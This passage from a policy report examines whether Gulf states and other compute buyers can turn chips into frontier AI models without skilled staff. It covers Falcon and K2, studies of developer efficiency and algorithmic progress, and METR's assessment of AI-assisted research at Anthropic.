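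The UAE could have paid for much larger runs than these. American export controls made chips hard to import between 2023 and late 2025, but TII had already rented them from a foreign cloud, so import controls can't fully explain why the runs weren't larger. The developers may have lacked people who could manage a much larger run, or decided that competing at the frontier wasn't worth the cost.

### Researchers from abroad

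Zalayat judges that the Gulf states have an acute shortage of skilled people and have to import experts. As a result, they adopt technology quickly without a solid scientific base and risk losing those experts in a crisis. This is a qualitative judgement from an institute that also wants Israel to invest in its own specialists, but the history of Falcon supports it.

Several of Falcon's main engineers came from LightOn, a French AI company. In 2023 three of them, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded Adaptive ML in Paris. Guilherme Penedo, who had led the work on Falcon's web data, moved to Hugging Face and built FineWeb, one of the most widely used public training datasets. TII turned to small models after they left, but many developers did so at the time, so the departures may not be the reason. Still, TII had paid for much of the experience that later benefited other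 organizations.

MBZUAI has been a steadier source of expertise. It opened in 2020 as the first university devoted to AI and has about 100 professors, most of them recruited from abroad. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. The MBZUAI institute that makes the K2 models also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can hire people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi. Hiring abroad is a sensible response to the shortage of experts, but it means that some of the expertise behind the UAE's models is outside the country.

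Humain said about 120 specialists had worked on ALLaM 34B. Llama 3 had many more contributors, though it was a far larger project. Saudi Arabia aims to train 100,000 AI experts by 2030, according to Zalayat. Most of them will presumably learn to apply AI rather than train large models, but they may still help put data centers to good use.

The two states could easily afford to outbid others for researchers. In January 2026, the UAE's AI minister said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Hiring fifty researchers for a year on the terms Meta offered Matt Deitke would cost about a tenth of that. But researchers also want strong colleagues and a cluster they can use immediately, and some turned down Meta's high offers. Zalayat warned that foreign experts might leave in a crisis, and the war with Iran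 began the following month. It is unclear how many left.

### Leicht's four goals

How much this shortage matters depends on what a state wants to do with its chips. In *Datacenter Delusions*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht distinguishes four goals for national compute. Leicht says little about the skills needed for the first three, so the last column of the table below draws mainly on what other developers had to do.

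| Goal | Why a state might want it | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized inference | To keep sensitive data at home, protect vital systems or get very fast responses | Running a secure data center, fitting models into local systems |
| All domestic inference | To prevent a foreign supplier from cutting off AI services | The same at a much larger scale, plus efficient use of chips for millions of requests |
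| Narrow training | To control specialized models for military or confidential uses | Preparing data, fine-tuning, testing |
| Frontier training | To own models as good as the best | Research judgement, a strong training recipe, keeping huge clusters running |

The Gulf states can do specialized inference and narrow training. The UAE's national oil company, ADNOC, already has a 70-billion-parameter model that draws on more than 50 years of the company's data, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in November 2026 ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and sales. ADNOC evidently found that its own system could not do everything the company wanted, or that OpenAI could do it sooner.

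Running all its AI inference at home would protect a country less than it seems to. Leicht points out that a state can stockpile oil but not AI tokens, so a cut in supply hurts at once. Local data centers would help with that, but the country would still need new foreign chips and models every few years, and in many places local inference would cost more than imported inference.

Leicht's main complaint is that many governments buy chips without choosing a goal. They assume a general-purpose cluster can serve any goal, but a secure center for military data, a cheap inference site and a frontier training cluster need different chips and buildings. China's local governments made a similar mistake when they built computing centers before they had customers.

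### Exporting compute

Leicht describes a fifth possibility, in which a state sells computing power abroad as it once sold oil. A major oil producer in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world output, and he thinks a comparable share of the world's computing power might give similar leverage. In his best case, the UAE would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s.

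The UAE seems to be far behind that. Humain's October agreement covers about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, Stargate's first 200 megawatts would power some 86,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 215,000 H100s. Other data centers in the UAE add to this, but probably not enough to reach 2 million.

An exporter needs people who can build quickly, supply power and cooling, replace faulty machines and sign long contracts, but not people who can design a model. Leicht suggests that the Gulf's lasting advantage could be its ability to take delivery of chips and get them running, which crowded electricity grids and planning rules make difficult elsewhere. The UAE has cheap energy, and its state companies plan power stations and data centers together. Even so, seventeen months after the announcement, it was unclear whether Stargate's first phase had opened,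 whereas xAI had built its first cluster in four months. American licensing and the war probably explain part of the delay.

### Hosting without learning to build

A state that hosts foreign developers can earn money from chips because its tenants bring the expertise. OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, so their engineers divide jobs across the chips and deal with failures. OpenAI decides which experiments to run. Local staff can learn a lot about construction, cooling and hardware, but little about why one training recipe is better than another. The security conditions on American chips probably limit local staff's access further.

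The income could be large. Fifty of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October agreement are for an unnamed American client, enough for about 15,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would bring in about $1.4 billion a year at the $11 per GPU-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, or almost $500 million at a third of that price. EnterpriseAM reports that the cloud company Nebius has made a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts on the Red Sea coast. It says a program of Humain's size needs paying tenants to justify the cost.

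Gulf funds can also profit by owning stakes in AI developers. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Cabral reports that the UAE's AI minister expects a few models to dominate the world market. If the minister is right, a stake in the developer of one of those models may be a better investment than a lower-ranked national model.

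The political benefit is harder to judge. According to Zalayat, Gulf rulers hope that the United States will defend their data centers as it once defended their oil. So far the influence has run mostly in the other direction. The UAE gained freer access to chips as a reward for carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Data centers that served American companies became targets during the war.

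Leicht writes that an exporter could apply pressure by restricting supply to raise prices, selling to countries that had started too late, or threatening to switch sides in a conflict between the United States and China. But a state that needs new American chips every few years can't easily threaten the United States, and Leicht accepts that seizing imported chips would be suicidal in normal times. G42's conversion into a mostly American-owned company would weaken this leverage further.

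A state that hosts computing for others can also build models, because it can reserve some chips for its own researchers, as SpaceX does. A tenth of Stargate's first 200 megawatts, used at an MFU of 40% for 90 days, would provide about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than thirty times what MBZUAI used for its largest K2-Horizon model. MBZUAI's researchers would face problems of scale that they have not met before, but they would at least get to practice solving them.

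### Whether attempts to catch up have failed

Leicht wrote in 2025 that every ambitious attempt to catch up with the frontier had failed, except possibly xAI's. That is too strong if catching up means building a model close to the best available at the time. DeepSeek had already done so with R1, and Meta came close in September 2026. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, now leads.

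The claim is better as a statement about staying near the frontier. By November 2026 both Meta and the best open-weight models were well behind. Anthropic is the clear exception, though its founders had worked on OpenAI's leading models, so arguably they never left the frontier. DeepSeek grew its own team and Meta bought much of its new one. All three companies had people who knew how to train a large model before they came close to the lead.

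No government project is among the successes, but none is known to have tried with frontier-scale compute. The largest published runs in the Gulf used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 3. These projects could have fallen short because they lacked either compute or skill, so we can't tell from them whether a state with enough chips would still fail. Leicht doubts that most of these governments are aiming at frontier training. G42 and Humain could provide a much better test by giving a local team 35,000 GB300s for a few months.

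## What a comparison of 809 language models shows

Companies and countries rarely change their chips without also changing their staff, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by studying individual cases. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do so with a statistical analysis of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some developers get far more from the same compute than others, but that compute matters most for reaching the frontier. A buyer with many chips and few experts can learn something from both findings, though less than the sample size suggests.

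### How the study works

Most of the data came from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran until March 2025, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and estimated each model's training compute with the usual formula. For 16 models, they relied on estimates of size and training data from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models.

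The sample contains far fewer than 809 pre-training runs. The researchers found that 770 leaderboard models were built on 211 base models, and most entries are therefore adapted versions of another entry. In the data, each adapted version has the same compute as its base model, so much of the comparison concerns fine-tuning.

The study fits this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

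Here y is the model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. Multiplying the compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

The period effect measures improvements that all developers share. The developer effect is a company's average advantage over small developers at the same compute and in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains.

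All these effects are in the same units, so each one has an equivalent in compute. Using M times as much compute adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. To match a developer's effect, M must be

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

A small developer would need about 61 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score as Microsoft, and about 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to get the same score as DeepSeek. To calculate these multiples, we divide each company's effect by 0.789 and raise 10 to the result. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives 10^1.783, and DeepSeek's is 0.282, which gives 10^0.357.

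### How much developers differ

The table applies the same conversion to all ten developers named in the study. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, assuming 0.789 is exact.

| Developer | Effect | Compute factor | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 62 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI (China) | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
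| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 390 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The results for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to use. On these figures, OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to several hundred times more efficient. The slope of 0.789 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.192. If Microsoft's effect stayed the same, its factor would be 27 with a slope one standard error higher and 227 with a slope one standard error lower.

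DeepSeek's last place is surprising, because its V3 model matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about an eleventh of the compute. The ranking is probably due to an error in the data. Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is the result of counting all 671 billion of its parameters in the formula for training compute. But V3 is a sparse model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so its training took an eighteenth of that compute. The study therefore greatly understates DeepSeek's efficiency, and it may also understate that of other developers of sparse models.

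Microsoft and Nvidia probably look more efficient than they were, because their small models learned from larger ones whose compute the study doesn't count. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) states that Microsoft's earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. But Microsoft was also skilled with data, since Phi-4 beat GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions.

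Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how large the omission can be. The study uses it as an example of progress because it slightly outscored an older Google model, Flan-UL2, with a fiftieth of the compute (10^21.4 FLOP against 10^23.1). But Nvidia made it from a 15.6-billion-parameter model that it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia removed the least important parts of that model and retrained the rest on 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*).

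The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. The original model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2. Not all of that should be attributed to Minitron 4B, since one large model can be the source of many small ones. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that their method reduced the compute needed to train a family of three models by a factor of 1.8, a real saving but far less than fiftyfold.

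The ranking also changes with model size. Across the whole sample, Microsoft appears 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but its lead shrinks to a factor of 1.3 when the regression covers only the 61 larger models from major developers. In that group, DeepSeek appears about seven times as efficient as Meta, despite the inflated figure for V3. Microsoft's skill was evidently in making small models, so a buyer who hired its team to run a huge cluster could not expect a 61-fold advantage in efficiency.

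### Why compute explains 80 to 90% of one thing and 32% of another

Two of the study's main findings seem to conflict. Compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, but for only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models.

The first figure covers the best model from the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best from the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. For each model, the researchers added up the contributions of compute, period, developer and model. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

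Compute explains 32% of the differences between models, and the developer's identity explains 14 to 18%. Another 47% is specific to the individual model, and shared progress over time accounts for the small remainder.

If every developer trained its model with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, compute would explain none of the differences between their scores. It would still account for most of each score, because a model trained with a millionth as much would have learned almost nothing. The first percentage is more relevant to a government that wants to know whether it can reach the frontier with few chips. The second, which leaves much more for skill to explain, is more relevant to a government that already has as many chips as its rivals and wants to know whether its model will be as good.

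The first percentage also depends on an arbitrary starting point for counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the scale of a small experiment. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower the shares to about 62% and 84%.

The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. In log-odds, GPT-4.5 gained 2.9 from additional compute, 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from its developer, and lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Compute alone would therefore account for more than the total improvement of 2.5.

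But the figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is an outsider's estimate, and it looks too high. At 10^27.6 FLOP, it is 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 and about three times the speculative figure for a leading model of 2026. A comment on a forum post about algorithmic progress gives a figure closer to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Using that figure and the same slope, compute would account for about three quarters of the improvement.

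Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates and still found compute to be the main cause of frontier progress. However, the best model in that version, with a score of 73.2%, is DeepSeek V3, whose compute figure is inflated. V3 actually used about four times as much compute as Llama 2. With a slope of 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute, that explains only about a quarter of its improvement over Llama 2. A proper correction would require refitting the whole equation, which would also change the slope. Other evidence suggests that compute probably is the largest factor at the frontier, but this study supports that claim less firmly than its headline figure implies.

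Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general exam. Some must come from errors in the compute figures. The study also gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so anything a company learned in that time appears as a difference between its models. Still, a buyer who pays an experienced company to train a model can't assume the result will be as good as that company's best work.

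### Buyers who are missing from the sample

The study includes only models that someone finished and tested. It leaves out buyers who never produced a model and GPUs that nobody used, such as most of India's subsidized pool in early 2026. This survivorship bias makes compute look more reliable than it is. Suppose ten new teams each get enough chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, eight of them give up, and the other two build models that score 50%. The data would show that 10²⁴ FLOP produces a score of 50%, but a ministry deciding whether to buy the chips also needs to know that eight of the ten teams gave up.

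The choice of named developers adds to the bias. Seven of the ten qualified because they had several models in the data and at least one that scored above 30%. The researchers added OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because their models were well known and performed well. All ten were more efficient than small developers on average, but a group chosen partly for high scores was likely to do well. None of the ten is a government laboratory.

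The measure of compute hides much of what engineers do. It counts only the arithmetic that went into the finished model, not idle chips, slow chips, failed runs or experiments. In the earlier illustration of two teams with 100,000 GPUs each, the study would record the loss from bad engineering as less compute, and only the loss from a bad training recipe as a lack of skill. xAI's low utilization, for example, would not have reduced its measured efficiency.

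Compute and skill also tend to go together, because rich developers can afford both. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling that works out how to turn compute into better models, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. The developer effects control for the part of a company's skill that stays constant. But if a company hires better researchers while it adds chips, as Meta did in 2025, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of their work.

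Like the illustration of the two teams, the equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough chips can always make up for a lack of skill. That assumption is wrong if an unskilled team's large runs fail. This is one of the most important possibilities, but failed runs never enter the data.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they added ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The omission limits how well the results apply today, since leading models now reason before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would.

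### How fast a training recipe goes out of date

A buyer with few experts will probably use an older recipe than its rivals, so it matters how quickly recipes improve. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of their sample. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year on average. But practically all of the gain had arrived by the middle period, between October 2023 and June 2024.

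The best-known earlier estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and a scaling law in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months and lists a similar halving time of nine months for image recognition. Like the comparison of 809 models, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

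Halving every 8.4 months means a 2.7-fold gain each year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both trends continue, the leaders' effective compute will grow about 13-fold a year. A buyer that matched the leaders today, but then bought no more chips and never updated its training methods, would have about 1/180 of their effective compute after two years.

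A newer study comes closer to measuring what computing power achieves when expertise stays the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had used the same training recipe for every size in a generation.

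On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on this scale, while the most capable models were improving by 0.55 points a year. A buyer who can copy a good recipe but can't improve it would therefore gain about as much from a tenfold larger training run as the most capable models gain in eight months. Separate estimates for the three Llama generations range from six to ten months. The recipe in this comparison was Meta's, and a novice team's recipe might benefit less from additional compute.

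Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that recipes improved about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They left out distilled models, so undisclosed teacher models are less of a problem than in the study of 809 models. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the effect of compute with only three Llama generations.

Estimates are higher for catching up to a level of capability that someone else has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked for the model that used the least compute to reach each level, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average across the levels, and 16-fold by the median. The results for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method is clearly unreliable at some of them.

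One critic objected that the numbers depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median didn't change. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests.

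| Source | Models or experiments | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, at the compute levels of each year | 2.1-fold |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025, small experiments | 1.6-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, shared progress only | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, distilled ones excluded | 6-fold |
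| Scher | 2023–2025, catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold |

These rates measure different things, so the spread does not come only from error. Catching up is faster partly because followers can train on the leaders' outputs and know that the goal is possible. That should encourage a buyer who would be content with last year's capabilities. At 16-fold a year, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ a year later, which is within reach of the Gulf's existing training runs. But the method tracks only the most efficient follower in the world at each level, so it is a poor guide to how an average team would do, and a worse one for a new team.

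Copying may be easier than the pace of progress suggests, at least for pre-training. In Patel and Han's small experiments, the gains from better data and better model design were almost independent, so a team could get most of the benefit of a better public dataset without changing its model. Patel and Han also think that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, where developers have published much less.

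### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates also vary because some improvements bring larger gains to developers with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that better methods made training about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the compute levels developers had reached by 2023. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. They conclude that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited developers with a lot of compute.

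Most of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which are both published, so a buyer with many chips can use them. The smaller improvements are less valuable than they seem because they overlap. When the researchers tested a set of changes one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. An inexperienced team that adopts the two big ideas and ignores many of the small ones may lose less than it expects, although some of the small ones also keep large training runs stable.

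Mertens and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found the largest differences in efficiency among smaller models. They also tested whether compute had become more productive over time, as it should if new methods help large models most. They estimated an increase, but it was not statistically significant. The two studies can both be right, because nearly every recent language model is a Transformer and the sample of 809 models starts seven months after the Chinchilla paper, so the two big improvements were already available to every developer in it.

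Because some gains grow with scale, an idea that will be valuable in a huge run may look unimpressive in a small test. Other ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale, and Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as describing many of these. A buyer with a big cluster can test ideas at large scale, which most university researchers cannot do, and this might help it recruit them. But without people who can choose the ideas and interpret the results, it would be running expensive tests at random.

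### How much compute it takes to invent better methods

Barnett's study of 36 innovations suggests that inventing better methods mostly hasn't taken huge amounts of compute. This weakens the case that idle GPUs would give a buyer with a small staff an advantage. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. The owners of large clusters got most of the benefit from the new design. Gundlach's team estimates that replacing the older LSTM design with Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

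A quarter of the innovations used almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and don't need a full training run to test. Some of these still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's data among GPUs to save memory, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A buyer with thousands of chips could easily supply that, but would still need someone to have the idea and write the software.

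Large clusters may matter more for research in future. If the trends in Barnett's data continue, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that need significant training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Most universities would not have enough computing power for this, but India's pool or a Gulf state's first shipment of GB300s would. Testing an idea at full scale afterwards often takes much more computing power.

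Even very inventive teams borrow most of their methods. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. A buyer of computing power can borrow all 17, since DeepSeek published its five. Barnett's list covers only open models, so it leaves out the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a buyer can't borrow.

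## Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If a model can do an engineer's or a researcher's work, a buyer could turn compute into skilled labor by running the model on its chips. Chips and skilled people, which this report has so far treated as separate purchases, would then no longer be separate, and K in the production function would produce L. A ministry with many idle GPUs and a dozen novices might need only the right software to build capable AI.

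Anthropic is the best place to look for this effect, because its staff use its Claude models heavily in their own research and it has let outsiders study the results. But Anthropic employs some of the most experienced researchers in the field, so studying it can show how much AI helps experts. The effect on people who have never trained a large model may be quite different.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

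METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. The data included test scores of unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to long extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

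METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

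METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants and did not hand over whole projects.

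The evidence for the doubling is better than the evidence for its cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such effects. Making a person 12 times as fast also doesn't make a company 12 times as fast, because other steps then limit the pace.

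Other causes of the acceleration are plausible too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. It also warns that the index favors tasks with answers that are easy to check.

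Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, and its team disagreed about some of the findings (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

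### What AI agents can do on their own

A buyer without experts needs to know how much an AI agent can do without skilled direction. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the leading models' horizon has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of four hours in early 2026 at a stricter success rate of 80%.

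METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Understanding AI noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few tasks hard enough to establish an upper limit.

Agents do much worse on everyday work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates from company data that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the difference from METR's four hours arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, who may need up to ten times as long as a specialist who knows the code. An inexperienced buyer has generally skilled programmers at best, so METR's figure may be closer to the time an agent would save it, although the buyer's work would be at least as messy as Google's.

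METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the training recipe and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. METR then estimated the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

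People had needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The break-even budgets for the agents ranged from $0 to $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle. He found many of them unoriginal but praised one low-level optimization from GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

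The speedrun is also harder than the work most inexperienced buyers need done, because volunteers had already found the easy gains. A team with a model FLOPs utilization of 10% needs to apply published methods, and could get four times as much from its chips by reaching 40%. By comparison, Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut language-model training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. That is valuable to Google, which had made the larger gains long before.

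Although the speedrun is good evidence about improving training recipes at small scale, it is weak evidence about running a large cluster. A two-minute training job gives an agent no practice with failing machines, overfilled storage or a loss spike in the fourth week. An agent could know every published remedy for these problems and still choose the wrong one, as the K2 Team's monitoring program did when it resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times.

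### Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

Even a large supply of AI researchers would need chips for experiments, so its value depends on how easily research labor and research compute replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year, and fitted the equation

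ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. If developers buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, so they replaced total compute with the number of such experiments a developer could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

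The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, even relative to wages, because models grew so fast. Over the same years, developers spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This looks like replacing labor with cheaper compute if the price is measured per calculation, but like spending developers couldn't avoid if it is measured per experiment.

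Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they admit that the lower estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which put it just within the range for complements rather than substitutes.

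AI speeds up coding more than other research work, so its effect also depends on how well code can substitute for that other work. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implies. If code and other research work are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, researchers write only as much code as they can use, and coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. If the two are good substitutes, a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

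Researchers' total output rises by nearly the same amount either way. Suppose coding originally took half their time and they now divide their time as well as possible. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding becomes 23 times as fast and output rises 2.7-fold, while at an elasticity of 2, coding becomes only 4.8 times as fast but output rises 2.9-fold.

AI progress would speed up less than that, because developers also need compute. If labor and compute have equal weights and developers add no chips, a 2.8-fold rise in labor increases research effort by a factor of 1.5 when the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and 1.8 when it is 2. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* used similar reasoning to estimate that engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. METR's November finding has superseded that estimate, but the reasoning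 still explains why a 12-fold gain reported by employees and a doubling of the company's pace can both be roughly right.

A buyer with idle GPUs, by contrast, gains more from AI labor when the elasticity is low. In the earlier table, K was 100 and L was 1. If AI raised L to 10, output would rise about ninefold with an elasticity of 0.5, but only by 43% with an elasticity of 2. The gain is large because the chips were idle for lack of labor. However, it depends on AI supplying the kind of labor that was missing. If the buyer lacks research judgement, a thousand competent programmers would not provide it.

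### Models of self-improving research

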